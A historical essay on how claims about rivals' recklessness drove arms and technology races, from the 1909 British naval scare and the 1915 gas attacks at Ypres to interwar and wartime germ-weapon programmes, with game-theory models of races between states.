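# How claims about rivals' recklessness have driven technology races

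## What a recklessness claim says and how it can speed up a race

States and companies have often justified dropping a limit on a dangerous technology by saying that a rival recognised no limits. They made this argument in the naval and gas races around the First World War and in the nuclear and biological programmes that followed, and they are making it now in the dispute between the United States and China over artificial intelligence. Some of these claims were false, some were true, and some were true about one thing and false about another.

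The reasoning behind a race can be undramatic. In March 1903 W. G. Nicholson wrote a memorandum for Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence about extending a railway from Quetta, in British India, to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson set out three possibilities. If only Britain built a line, it gained a defensive advantage. If only Russia built one, it gained an offensive advantage. If both built, the advantages cancelled out and both had spent a good deal of money. From these possibilities Nicholson concluded that Britain should build. The political scientist Robert Jervis reprinted the passage in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) and pointed out that Nicholson never mentioned a fourth possibility, that neither side builds.

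Nicholson left mutual restraint off the list without calling the Russians reckless. People who make a recklessness claim explicitly rule it out. They say that a rival accepts no ethical, legal or safety limit on a technology, so waiting for the rival to hold back is pointless. Restraint here means that a side keeps a limit on building, testing or using a technology when it could drop that limit. A technology race is a contest in which each side speeds up its work because it expects the other to reach the technology first.

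A recklessness claim combines three judgements about a rival's capability (what it can do), intention (what it wants to do) and limits (what it refuses to do). For a Russian railway to Seistan, the questions were whether Russia could lay the track, whether it wanted a route towards India, and whether it would have left the line unbuilt for as long as Britain did. Answering one question does not settle the others. A hostile government may badly want a weapon and still refuse to test it on prisoners, and a government with no hostile aims may run a laboratory without safety rules. Photographs of a factory are evidence of its owners' capability but show very little about what they would refuse to do with it.

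Limits are also the hardest of the three to observe, because the evidence for them is that something did not happen. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, noted that crises, occupations and new weapons attract attention, while cooperative acts can seem like nonevents. American leaders inferred little from the Soviet Union's willingness to sign the Austrian State Treaty in 1955 or from its withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War.

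### Two tests of accuracy

A recklessness claim can be judged by the evidence available at the time or by what later records showed. Jervis drew this distinction for perceptions of all kinds and warned that the two tests often produce different results. Robert Vansittart, the permanent head of the British Foreign Office, correctly concluded soon after Hitler took power that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the status quo. But when military officials disagreed, he replied that he "knew the Germans better", and it is not clear that he had more evidence than they did or had reasoned better from it.

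Conversely, a reasonable claim can turn out to be wrong. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* gives the example of American physicists in 1942, who were right to press for an atomic bomb based on the limited intelligence available to them, although the German effort they feared was not serious.

Even when every record is open, it may be impossible to establish what a state intended. In 1988, Jervis still thought it uncertain whether Britain had read Germany's aims correctly before 1914. It is often hard to distinguish what a statesman believed from what he wanted others to think he believed. A single case also cannot show that an analyst estimated a probability badly. An analyst who put the chance of a secret programme at nine in ten may have judged well even if none existed.

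### Spirals of fear and failures of deterrence

A claim about a rival's limits does more to speed up a race when one side can't arm without alarming the other, which is usually the case. In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes for its safety make the other less safe and provoke a response. Between the wars, the British politician Ramsay MacDonald assured the Japanese that "Nobody wanted Japan to be insecure". No doubt he meant it, but as Jervis observed, a navy large enough to keep Britain's shipping lanes open also threatened any country with a coast to raid or trade to cut off.

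The dilemma gets worse when leaders do not see it. In 1949 Senator Tom Connally suggested to Dean Acheson, the US secretary of state, that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the new NATO treaty. Acheson agreed, and recalled the biblical warning that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty was evidence of guilt. Richard Perle, later an assistant secretary of defense, once similarly argued that a country unsure of Soviet intentions should arm, because if the Russians proved peaceful it would only have wasted money. His argument leaves out any weapons the Russians might build in response.

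Jervis compared two models of conflict. In the spiral model, based on the First World War, each side wrongly sees the other as a menace and confirms the other's fears by relying on threats. In the deterrence model, based on the Second World War, an aggressor underestimates its opponents' willingness to fight, and their attempts at compromise encourage it. An alarming claim about the rival makes things worse in the first situation but may prevent a disaster in the second. Much of the disagreement between supporters of the two models is therefore about what the particular rival wants.

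States have made both mistakes. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their beliefs about the origins of the First World War. Baroch (1982), in *The Mirror-Image Fallacy*, made a similar complaint about American policy towards the Soviet Union and called the hopes of the détente years an illusion. Jervis tentatively judged that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, but noted that scholars study conflicts far more than peaceful relations. It is still disputed whether American claims about threats have mostly been exaggerated, a charge known as threat inflation.

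He also cautioned that mounting hostility does not prove that misperception caused it. The United States and Japan exchanged threats throughout the 1930s, and misperceptions were common, but the threats mostly revealed aims that were incompatible from the start, because Japan would not give up dominance of China and the United States would not accept it. In any race, work that speeds up after a recklessness claim may likewise have had other causes.

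### Three games

Simple game-theory models can show when a claim that a rival is reckless should change a government's decision. Suppose a government must decide whether to keep or drop a limit without knowing what its rival will do, and let p be the chance that the rival drops restraint. The table shows how much the government values each outcome.

| Outcome | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma | Technology that harms its builders |
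|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Government alone drops restraint | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Both drop restraint | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Government alone restrains | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restraint pays | if p is below 1/3 | never | always |

In an assurance game, each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint, and otherwise does not. Jervis illustrated this with Rousseau's stag hunt, in which the hunters all eat well if everyone stays at his post, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. With the numbers above, the expected value of restraint is 4(1 − p) + 0p, or 4 − 4p, and that of dropping it is 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p. Restraint is the better choice when 4 − 4p > 3 − p, or p < 1/3.

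When the government estimates a probability of p = 0.2 that its rival accepts no limits, restraint is worth 3.2 and dropping it is worth 2.8. If an adviser's claim that the rival is reckless raises that estimate to 0.5, restraint is worth 2.0 and dropping it is worth 2.5. The government then drops its limit, even though neither its aims nor the technology has changed.

How easily a recklessness claim reverses a state's choice to restrain depends on how bad it is to restrain alone. If good inspection gives early warning of cheating and so raises the value of restraining alone from 0 to 1.5, the break-even point moves from 1/3 to 2/3, and the same claim no longer reverses the choice. Jervis thought fear of restraining alone drove the security dilemma more than anything else. States that can survive being cheated don't need to act on the first ambiguous sign.

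The prisoner's dilemma differs from the stag hunt in one payoff. Dropping restraint alone is now worth 5, so the expected value of dropping it is 5 − 3p, which is greater than 4 − 4p whatever p is. In a single round, the government would therefore race even against a rival it trusted completely, so a recklessness claim may still serve as a public justification but does not cause the race. If the two sides face the same choice repeatedly with no fixed end, the game comes to resemble the stag hunt, and expectations about the rival matter again.

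In the final case, dropping restraint alone is again worth 3, but a race in which both sides drop it is worth −1 because the technology harms the people who build it, as a germ weapon would if it spread back to its makers. Dropping restraint is then worth 3 − 4p, always one less than keeping it. Even if the recklessness claim is true and the rival is certain to go ahead, the other side has no reason to follow, because restraint yields 0 and joining in yields −1.

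A government's own words can change p, which the argument so far has treated as unaffected by them. In the stag hunt, a hunter who voices suspicion of the others makes them fear that he is about to leave his post. This makes them more likely to leave theirs, which gives him more reason to leave his. A false recklessness claim can come true in this way. The second test of accuracy must therefore depend on what the rival was doing when the speaker made the claim, because a programme that the rival started in response does not show that the claim was true when made.

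### Beliefs that concessions do not move

A rise in p would matter less if later evidence could bring it down again. Suppose a government thinks its rival is equally likely to be reckless or restrained, so p is 0.5, and the rival then cuts its armed forces. If the government thinks a restrained rival is four times as likely as a reckless one to make such a cut, the odds of recklessness fall from 1:1 to 1:4 and p falls to 0.2, which makes restraint the better choice again in the assurance game. But if the government is convinced that a reckless rival would have been just as likely to make the cut, p stays at 0.5.

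Holsti (1962), in *The belief system and national images*, started from the premise that decision-makers act on their image of a state, whether or not it is accurate. He studied John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, who held what later writers call a bad-faith belief about the Soviet Union, a fixed view of an enemy in which even its concessions count as proof of hostility. Dulles attributed friendlier Soviet conduct to weakness or failure, so it did not change his view of the Soviet leaders. When Nikita Khrushchev cut Soviet forces in the mid-1950s, Dulles inferred a threatening motive, according to Jervis, although a disinterested observer would have seen the cuts as at least partly cooperative.

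The belief changed slowly. Ullrich found in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation* that Eisenhower and Dulles altered their view of the Soviet Union only in 1956, after years of change in the country following Stalin's death. Michael Sullivan, another scholar of international relations, questioned the link between Dulles's beliefs and American actions. His doubt seems fair, since Dulles did not make American policy alone.

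### How a hawk can start a conflict by talking

In the games so far, a government changed course because its beliefs about its rival changed. Talk can also start a conflict without conveying any information about the rival. Baliga and Sjöström (2012) model how this happens in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*.

The leaders of countries A and B each choose a hawkish or a dovish action. A dove who meets a hawk loses d. A hawk who meets a dove gains μ. Acting hawkishly also has a cost, c, which differs between leaders and which each knows only for himself. If both are doves, both get 0. Writing p for the chance that the other leader is hawkish, a leader's net gain from acting hawkishly is

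μ − c + (d − μ)p.

When d is larger than μ, this gain rises with p, so each leader wants to be hawkish if he expects the other to be hawkish. Leaders with a cost below μ are always hawkish, and those with a cost above d are always dovish. Moderates, whose costs fall between μ and d, do what they expect the other leader to do.

The game now includes a provocateur in country A, who wants A to be hawkish and B to be dovish, and everyone knows it. He knows how hawkish A's leader is, but he can only make a public statement. In equilibrium, the provocateur makes it only when A's leader is a weak moderate, someone who would have kept the peace but will turn hawkish out of fear. B's leader understands this, so when he hears the statement he expects A to turn hawkish and turns hawkish himself, unless he is a dove in all circumstances. A's leader foresees B's reaction and turns hawkish too, so both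 leaders' predictions come true without anyone having lied.

The provocateur's silence also does harm, because B's leader can infer from it that A's leader is not one of the weak moderates, who would have been peaceful, and so becomes a little more suspicious. For example, suppose μ is 1, d is 3, and the costs are spread evenly between 0 and 5. Without a provocateur, each leader is hawkish with probability 1/3. After a provocation, the probability rises to 3/5 for B's leader and to 1 for A's leader. After silence, it is about 0.35 for B's leader, slightly above 1/3. Every type of leader on both sides, including the most hawkish, does worse with a provocateur than without one.

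A recklessness claim fits this model when the rival treats it as information about the speaker's own government. When an official announces that the enemy accepts no limits, the enemy may take this as a sign that the official's side is about to abandon its own limits.

The result depends on strong assumptions. The leaders play the game only once, the provocateur's aims are common knowledge, and he can tell what the leader of his own country is inclined to do. If he can't, a provocation in calm times may backfire, with B turning hawkish while A stays dovish. The model also has a second equilibrium in which everybody ignores the talk, so Baliga and Sjöström proved that talk can start a conflict, but not that it will. They found that this second equilibrium can disappear when a leader gains enough popularity at home by answering a provocation harshly.

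The provocateur also loses his power when μ is larger than d, because toughness then makes the other side back down. The earlier table shows the same reversal if dropping restraint alone is worth 5 and a joint race is worth −1. Restraint is then the better choice only when p is above 1/2, so a stronger warning about the rival becomes a reason to hold back. During the Cold War, people disagreed about which of these situations they were in.

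### What knowing a rival's progress does to risk

Claims that a rival is reckless often come with claims that the rival is ahead in some weapon or technology. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, asked whether states take fewer risks when they know how far along a rival is.

In their model two states race to build a powerful and dangerous military technology. Each has a given research capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its performance, k, is its capability minus s, so caution costs speed. State 1 wins with probability

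e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)),

where m stands for the decisiveness of the race. At a low m luck plays a large part, and at a very high m the slightest lead settles the matter. The winner then puts the technology to use. With probability s it works, and with probability 1 − s it causes a disaster that strikes both states. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster 0, and a safe win by the rival 1 − η, where η measures the enmity between the two.

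Knowing a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, because the laggard has little hope and the leader can be careful without losing. When they learn they are close, they cut safety in order to win. When the race is as decisive as possible, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by η, up to a maximum of 1. If η is 0.9, a lead of 0.9 allows complete safety, a lead of 0.45 allows a safety level of 0.5, and a lead of 0.09 allows only 0.1, at which the winner causes a disaster nine times in ten.

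Openness therefore increases risk in some races and reduces it in others. In simulations with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of both sides' capabilities produced more risk than private knowledge when m was above about 6, and less when it was below. States that did not know even their own capability were the safest, or at least never less safe than those with private knowledge. Hostility also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a related model in which a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

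Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with historical examples. They interpret the missile gap, a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles, as a race that secrecy made worse. They see the reverse in the launch of Sputnik in October 1957, when a public test revealed a close contest and Eisenhower gave the delayed American satellite project new priority. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s without setting off such a race among its rivals. These examples show how the model might apply, but they are too few and too open to other explanations to test it.

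One extension of the model comes close to a recklessness claim. If one state is less concerned about a disaster than the other, it cuts safety, and its more careful rival then chooses less safety than it would have against an equally careful opponent. Emery-Xu and colleagues attributed the lesser concern to autocracies, by analogy with evidence that democracies take more care to limit casualties in war. This is an assumption, and the model provides no evidence for it. A government that wrongly believed its rival was less concerned would presumably lower its own safety too.

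The paper acknowledges several simplifications. In its model, the trade-off between safety and speed is fixed and known to everyone, and decisiveness and research budgets are fixed. States cannot stay out of the race, spy, choose what to disclose or make agreements. The model also excludes false reports, an omission that matters more for recklessness claims. A state either knows its rival's true capability or knows only the range of possibilities. The AI researcher Missy Cummings, quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thinks that advances in AI are relatively easy to fake, and that other countries could then spend heavily trying to match abilities that may be unachievable.

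## The British naval scare of 1909 and the first gas attacks of 1915

In the autumn of 1908 the German navy promised contracts for two large warships to shipyards in Danzig and Hamburg, months ahead of its published timetable. The British Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, found out. In March 1909 the government told Parliament that Germany might have 17 modern battleships by the spring of 1912, and the opposition thought 21 or more were possible. Germany had ten modern battleships in the spring of 1912.

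The ships were dreadnoughts, named after a British battleship of 1906 that outclassed all earlier ones. (The counts include the faster battle cruisers.) Germany's Fleet Laws fixed how many dreadnoughts it would start building each year, so British planners thought they knew what to expect. The alarm of 1909 rested on a claim that Germany was now secretly exceeding this limit.

Britain had tried restraint first. Reginald McKenna, the minister responsible for the navy as First Lord of the Admiralty, told the Commons in July 1909 that Britain had laid down only eight large armoured ships in three years, hoping that others would build less too, while Germany had laid down eleven (Hansard, *Shipbuilding Naval Policy*). Britain had a comfortable lead during this period, with ten dreadnoughts built or building in early 1908 to Germany's five, by McKenna's account in Hansard's *House of Commons*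 (1909).

### True reports and a wrong conclusion

David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, dismissed the evidence of secret shipbuilding as "contractors' gossip", and many historians have agreed with him. Matthew Seligmann went through the Admiralty's papers for *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* and found that the evidence was much better than gossip.

Philip Dumas, the British naval attaché in Berlin, seems to have told the Admiralty in August 1908 that German yards were starting ships early to keep their men employed during a slump. His successor, Herbert Heath, reported in October that the German navy had already placed contracts for two ships from the following year's programme. In February 1909 Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who worked for the arms firm Vickers, tried to visit the Schichau yard at Danzig. The yard refused to let him in, so he walked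 out on the ice in front of it and saw work under way on the keel of a large battleship whose contract was not due until April.

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, head of the German navy office, admitted in the Reichstag at the end of March that his office had promised the two contracts early. He said he had wanted a better price, that any early work was the yards' own affair, and that he still expected delivery 36 months after the official contract date of 1 April 1909.

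The Admiralty was right that Germany had departed from its timetable, but it assumed that German yards could finish a dreadnought in little more than two years, when they needed 36 to 40 months. A ship officially started on 1 April 1909 would have been ready in April 1911 at a two-year pace, but at the real pace it would be ready between April and August 1912, too late for the spring count.

Seligmann attributes the mistake to the limits of what the attachés could see. They toured excellent shipyards and the expanding gun shops of Krupp, the main German arms manufacturer, but saw little of the navy's habit of changing designs halfway through, or of the late deliveries from the combine that made nearly all its armour plate. Capability ought to be the easiest part of a claim about a rival to check, yet the British misjudged the ships even though the attachés had reported accurately on the factories.

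The Admiralty also had an innocent explanation, since Dumas's August report was close to what Tirpitz told the Reichstag in March. But Tirpitz had previously denied ordering ships ahead of schedule, and once he admitted it, his other assurances carried little weight. Admiral Sir John Fisher, the navy's professional head, wrote, "The fact is we must have a large margin against lying!"

Seligmann's evidence counts against the suggestion that the Admiralty invented the danger to get more money. McKenna had built his career on cutting expenditure, and he risked it by threatening to resign over the ships. One of the Sea Lords, the admirals on the Admiralty's board, gave the same figures of 17 and 21 in a private letter to a fellow officer. In January 1913, long after the public scare had passed, an internal naval intelligence paper still treated the early contracts as fact.

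### The arms manager

H. H. Mulliner, who ran the Coventry Ordnance Works, has often been blamed for the scare. In May 1906 he warned the Admiralty that Krupp was greatly expanding its capacity to make heavy guns and mountings. He had an obvious motive. According to Arming All Sides' *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, an account by a group that campaigns against the arms trade, the plant his firm had invested in for making big guns was standing idle. He kept up his warnings for three years and met ministers at Downing Street on 3 March 1909, shortly before the government published its naval estimates.

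Mulliner was right that Krupp was expanding. But the Admiralty had known this since 1905, and Captain Henry Jackson wrote on Mulliner's letter that confirmation "from an unprejudiced source is desirable". When Mulliner wrote again in July 1908, the director of naval intelligence noted that Mulliner had only confirmed what the attachés were already reporting. McKenna told Parliament in 1911 (Hansard) that Germany's ability in November 1908 to build ships faster had not existed in May 1906. Arming All Sides credits the Downing Street meeting with a profound effect on policy. The meeting may have helped persuade ministers, but the Sea Lords had already signed a joint statement about the German acceleration in January, seven weeks earlier.

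The Admiralty discounted Mulliner because his firm would profit from a bigger navy, yet it relied on Dawson, whose firm would profit as well. Seligmann thinks it trusted Dawson because of his naval background. Dawson's reports proved accurate, and some were reassuring. For example, he reported finding no unknown warships on the slips at Hamburg.

The affair went badly for Mulliner. In April the government proposed a trial order for Coventry, according to Hansard (1909), but he soon lost his post. Coventry received large orders only after a retired admiral had replaced him.

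### Forecasts for 1912

McKenna presented the naval estimates on 16 March 1909, and Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, replied with higher forecasts. That week *The Spectator* (1909), a weekly magazine, called the government's calculations "so confused and so tentative" that it declined to go into them.

| Forecast | German dreadnoughts by spring 1912 |
|---|---|
| McKenna, if Germany sped up its next four ships | 17 |
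| Balfour, if Germany started eight ships in 1909, as he believed it had in 1908 | 21 |
| Balfour, if it then added four more in April 1910 | 25 |
| German government, through the British foreign secretary | fewer than 13 |
| Actual number, according to Seligmann | 10 |

Arming All Sides puts the actual number at nine. On either count, the only one of these forecasts that came true was the German government's.

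On 29 March Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, told the Commons that Germany had declared it would not have 13 dreadnoughts until the end of 1912. Germany had promised only two contracts early, but the Admiralty had assumed it might do the same for four. Grey said in Hansard's *Vote of Censure* that if McKenna had erred, it was by overestimating. He accepted the declaration as honest, but pointed out that it was not binding and that Germany could stockpile guns and mountings without breaking it.

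By then the number of German ships had become a partisan issue. The Conservative MP George Wyndham had coined the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and the opposition had moved a vote of censure to force the government to order all eight at once. Inside the cabinet, McKenna had asked for six, while Lloyd George and Winston Churchill, then president of the Board of Trade, offered four. In the estimates, the government provided for four and asked for power to order four more if German building made them necessary.

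In July the government confirmed the second four ships, but its reasons had shifted. McKenna still mentioned one German ship started early, but he put more weight on new dreadnought programmes in Italy and Austria, and on the long-term danger of merely matching a foreign power's rate of building. By March 1910 he could count only 13 German dreadnoughts completed or under construction, and Germany had not yet ordered the next four (Hansard 1910).

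In *The World Crisis*, his history of the war, Churchill recalled that the Admiralty had asked for six ships, its critics had offered four, and "we finally compromised on eight". Five of the eight were not ready until after 1912, the supposed danger year. Germany had built no secret dreadnoughts, and Churchill wrote that he and Lloyd George had been "strictly right" on the figures. But he thought that they had been wrong about the larger danger and that McKenna had been right.

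Germany's published programme would give it 33 dreadnoughts, which Grey called the most powerful fleet the world had yet seen, and its army was already far stronger than Britain's. Grey also pointed out that, however good relations were, a superior German navy could end Britain's independence, while Britain's army was too small to threaten Germany's, no matter how large the British navy grew. It was reasonable to think that Britain would have to build a new fleet, but the case for ordering eight ships in one year relied on an incorrect date for when the German ships would be ready.

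Grey saw the security dilemma more clearly than most participants in the debate. He told the Commons that people in Germany feared a British attack, a fear he called wild, and that debates like this one fed it. He suggested that the two admiralties exchange information on their building directly, so that each could say it knew what the other was doing. Germany did not take up the suggestion at the time. According to Grey, Germany said it would build the same number of ships whatever Britain did. If that was true, British restraint could not have slowed the German programme, and the British scare did not speed it up. But the scare damaged trust. Arming All Sides reports that when Churchill proposed a year's holiday in naval building in 1912, Tirpitz dismissed it as another dishonest manoeuvre like the Mulliner scare.

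### What the law said about gas

The British had worried in 1909 about a timetable Germany had set for itself, whereas the dispute in 1915 was over a limit that all the main powers had accepted by treaty. Parties to the Hague Declaration of 1899, reproduced in the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, agreed not to use projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Britain joined in August 1907. In his letter of accession, in FCDO (1907), the British minister quoted the promise without the word "sole", a word that later mattered a good deal.

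The Declaration covered only gas delivered by projectiles, and it would lapse if a state outside the agreement joined the war. But the Hague Regulations of 1899 and 1907 also prohibited "poison or poisoned weapons" in Article 23(a) and materials that caused unnecessary suffering in Article 23(e). A legal note in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899* treats the Declaration as an application of these older customary rules to one kind of weapon. On that view, the gaps in the Declaration did not make gas lawful.

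Both sides used irritants before Ypres. French troops began the war with a small stock of tear-gas cartridges of a type developed for the police, and fired some in August 1914, apparently without the Germans noticing. The German army fired shells containing an irritant at Neuve-Chapelle in October, again with no noticeable effect, and tear-gas shells at the Russians in January 1915. Because the German shells also contained shrapnel or explosive, their makers could say that spreading gas was not the shells' sole object.

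### The accusations and the attack at Ypres

In April 1915 German army communiqués accused the French of using asphyxiating gas. On 17 April one claimed that the British had fired asphyxiating gas shells and bombs east of Ypres, in Belgium, the day before. In the late afternoon of 22 April, German troops north of Ypres released a cloud of chlorine towards two French divisions, one of them largely Algerian. The French line broke over several kilometres. The Germans had too few reserves to exploit the gap, and Canadian and other troops closed it over the following days.

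The charge against the British was false, since they had no gas weapons in the field. The charge against the French was partly true, since they had used tear gas, but they had not used anything like chlorine, which kills by damaging the lungs. The German command had approved the chlorine plan in January and had the gas in place at Ypres by about 11 April, so the supposed British attack of 16 April cannot have prompted the plan. British officers later concluded that the communiqués were meant to prepare an excuse. The dates are consistent with this, but they do not show whether the men who wrote the communiqués knew of the plan.

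German officials defended the attack by arguing that the Declaration banned only projectiles, whereas this gas had drifted from the trenches on the wind. They were right about the Declaration, but they had no good answer to the separate ban on poison. They also argued that France had used gas first and that Germany was replying in kind. France probably had fired the first tear gas of the war, but a reprisal is supposed to answer a known breach and be in proportion to it. The German army had barely noticed the few French cartridges, and a cloud that killed hundreds of men was out of proportion to them.

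Allied wartime reports exaggerated the death toll of the attack on 22 April 1915, putting it at 5,000, while later estimates run from about 800 to 1,400. But their central charge, that Germany had brought lethal gas into the war, was true. More than a week before the attack, a German deserter had given the French a detailed and accurate description of the plan, but Allied commanders discounted it and did little in response. In 1909, by contrast, the Admiralty had drawn the worst conclusion from an early contract.

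### The British reply

Sir John French, the British commander in France, asked for similar weapons the day after the attack. Lord Kitchener, the war secretary, replied that gas was against the rules of war and that he must consult the government before sinking to the Germans' level. The government agreed within weeks. Kitchener told the House of Lords in May that British troops could not be left at such a disadvantage. Herbert Asquith, the prime minister, privately told the King that gas from cylinders perhaps did not breach the letter of the Hague agreement, which was the same argument the Germans made.

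The British case for dropping restraint rested on what the enemy had already done, whereas the alarm of 1909 had rested on forecasts. Germany used chlorine again near Ypres on 24 April, repeatedly in May, and against the Russians at the end of that month. In terms of the assurance game, it was now certain that the rival would not hold back, but still unclear how much Britain would lose by holding back alone. Masks offered protection without retaliation, and they improved quickly, but the first ones were little more than wet pads, and few commanders were willing to rely on defence.

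Britain first used chlorine at Loos, in northern France, on 25 September 1915. In places the gas hung over the British trenches or blew back into them. Gas injured more than 2,600 British soldiers in the battle, most of them by Britain's own gas, but killed only seven. Total British losses at Loos were between 50,000 and 60,000 killed, wounded and missing. Gas could evidently harm the side that used it, but the harm was never bad enough to persuade either side to stop.

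Each side then looked for a gas that the other's masks would not stop. In December 1915 the Germans attacked the British near Ypres with a mixture containing phosgene, which is more lethal than chlorine, and caused about 1,070 casualties, 120 of them fatal. France was firing phosgene shells at Verdun by early 1916. Both armies were now using projectiles made solely to spread gas, which the Declaration forbade under any interpretation. Germany introduced mustard gas in July 1917. It killed a smaller share of its victims but burned skin and eyes as well as lungs, and it put some 14,000 British soldiers out of action in about three weeks. The French and British also used it before the war ended.

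The usual estimate for the whole war is about 1.3 million gas casualties and 90,000 deaths. More than half the deaths were Russian, and since Russian records were poor, the total is uncertain. In February 1918 the Red Cross appealed to the warring countries to give up gas, but each side blamed the other for using it first. There was no general ban on its use until the Geneva Protocol of 1925.

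## Germ weapons and the fear of Germany, 1925–1945

After the gas attacks of the First World War, the 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of both poison gas and germ weapons, though germ weapons hardly existed yet. France suggested a protocol against gas, and Poland proposed adding germ weapons, according to NTI, an American organisation that works against weapons of mass destruction. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2026) reprints the text, in which the parties promised not to use gas against one another and to "extend this prohibition to the use of bacteriological methods of warfare".

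The Geneva Protocol banned the use of germ weapons but not their study, testing or stockpiling, and nobody was responsible for checking compliance. When France ratified it in 1926, it declared that it would be bound only towards other parties, and no longer towards any enemy that broke the rules or whose allies did. Britain and many other states made the same reservations, which turned the treaty into a ban on first use. Japan and the United States signed but did not ratify until the 1970s.

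In principle the Protocol created an assurance game, but it still allowed governments to make germ weapons, and a government that wanted to be able to answer a germ attack in kind needed its own. So a claim about what an enemy was preparing could justify a programme long before anyone had broken the treaty.

### Wickham Steed's documents

Suspicion of Germany had real grounds. In 1915 German agents in the United States infected horses and cattle bound for the Allies, and *Instances of Biowarfare in World War I (1914–1918)*, by Nikolakakis, Michaleas and colleagues (2024), describes a systematic German campaign against animals in enemy and neutral countries. Although the German army had released chlorine at Ypres, its General Staff would not use germs against people. It rejected a proposal to attack London and the British ports with plague from Zeppelins because the laws of war forbade it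 (Geissler, 2004, *Viren als biologische Kampfmittel*).

In the summer of 1934 Henry Wickham Steed, a former editor of The Times and a long-standing critic of Germany, published an article in the monthly review The Nineteenth Century. He claimed that a secret "Air Gas Attack" department of the German War Office had been running tests in London and Paris since 1931 to find out how best to spread germs or gas through their underground railways.

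Steed's evidence was a set of documents, mostly letters between this department and German firms. He said they had come to him through "various non-Jewish channels", according to a report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. He presumably specified this to forestall the charge that victims of the Nazis had invented them. According to The Spectator's *Poison Germs in War*, the review's editor had also examined the documents. The German government called the article "a crime against Europe and humanity" and denied that either the documents or the department existed. General Sir Ian Hamilton, who had commanded at Gallipoli, thought that the danger of war came from people who tried to convince nations of their neighbours' evil intentions.

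Nobody ever proved the documents genuine. Martin Hugh-Jones, an epidemiologist who wrote a history of the affair, thought forgery was possible but unlikely (Hugh-Jones (1991)). He explained the Paris tests with an anecdote, attributed to the French physiologist André Mayer, about two German students who dropped bacterial cultures onto the Métro tracks. Mayer's son could not remember hearing the story. Even if genuine, the documents might have recorded only a minor experiment. Geissler found that the German armed forces lost interest in germ warfare after 1918 and did not regain it until the Second World War had begun. The one larger event he found in those years was a secret meeting of army medical advisers in February 1925.

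The story had a limited effect on British planning. When an MP asked about it on 4 July 1934, Stanley Baldwin, answering for the prime minister, noted the German denial and said that the government already kept the Underground's vulnerability under constant observation (Hansard). Maurice Hankey, the cabinet secretary, had been asking about germ warfare before the article appeared, but it gave him another argument. In 1936 the government set up a committee on germ warfare, with Hankey as chairman. The committee dealt mainly with defence, and its work led to stocks of vaccine and an emergency network of public-health laboratories.

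Steed's article was treated as evidence for longer than it deserved. A secret American report of November 1944, excerpted by the University of Oxford, still said it was "believed possible" that his documents were genuine.

### French laboratories and potato beetles

France had the earliest sustained germ weapons programme among the western Allies. *Biological and Toxin Weapons*, a 1999 history from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, dates the first French research to 1921–26 and a revival to 1935–40, as Germany rearmed. After France fell in June 1940, a German team that included the bacteriologist Heinrich Kliewe inspected the French laboratories at Le Bouchet and found work on anthrax and other diseases. The Germans assumed that the French had kept the British informed and concluded that Britain took germ weapons seriously too. Kliewe later told American interrogators that this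 was when they learned "how promising the enemy considered this field" (quoted in Garrett, *The Colorado Potato Beetle Goes to War*).

Britain was in fact starting a programme that summer for the same reason. According to Geissler and Guillemin, in *German flooding of the Pontine Marshes in World War II*, British officials cited the threat of German germ weapons in July 1940 to justify a research unit at Porton Down, the existing chemical weapons station. The unit was meant to allow Britain to retaliate. Each government inferred the other's intentions from some evidence of its capability, without evidence of a plan to attack.

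Suspicion extended even to the potato beetle. In December 1941 Hankey, by then a minister, told Churchill that a few Colorado beetles had turned up in southern England and Wales in circumstances that suggested an unnatural cause. He had found no containers or other suspicious objects, but he "would not trust the Germans, if driven to desperation". He asked for permission to prepare and received it on 2 January 1942. In April a German agent reported that an American aircraft had brought 15,000 of the beetles to England. Germany then set up a Potato Beetle Defence Service, which soon began breeding beetles to drop on English fields. In June 1944 Kliewe's office reported that they were ready for use.

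Garrett suspects that the first beetles arrived by accident with American goods, and that German observers mistook British pest control for preparations to attack. This is a guess, but it fits the dates, since Germany did not breed beetles on a large scale until June 1943. There is little evidence that Germany ever used them.

British preparations went much further. Scientists tested anthrax bombs on a Scottish island in 1942 and 1943, and Britain stockpiled five million infected cattle cakes to use against German livestock if Germany attacked first. In 1944 Churchill ordered half a million anthrax bombs from the United States, but the war ended before any arrived. A 1981 television report alleged that Churchill had advocated using anthrax. Jones and Lewis (1987) rejected this in *Churchill's Anthrax Bombs*. R. V. Jones had been one of Britain's chief scientific intelligence officers during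 the war, so he was well informed but not detached. Still, the order for bombs is compatible with a policy of reprisal.

### The American programme and the botulinum warning

In 1940, scientists meeting at the National Institute of Health generally thought that germ warfare was no significant menace to the United States. Opinion had changed by February 1942, when a committee of biologists advised the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, to prepare both defensive and offensive measures. The biologists had little information about any enemy, but they reasoned that "the wise assumption" was that a nation at war would vigorously use any method that seemed to offer an advantage.

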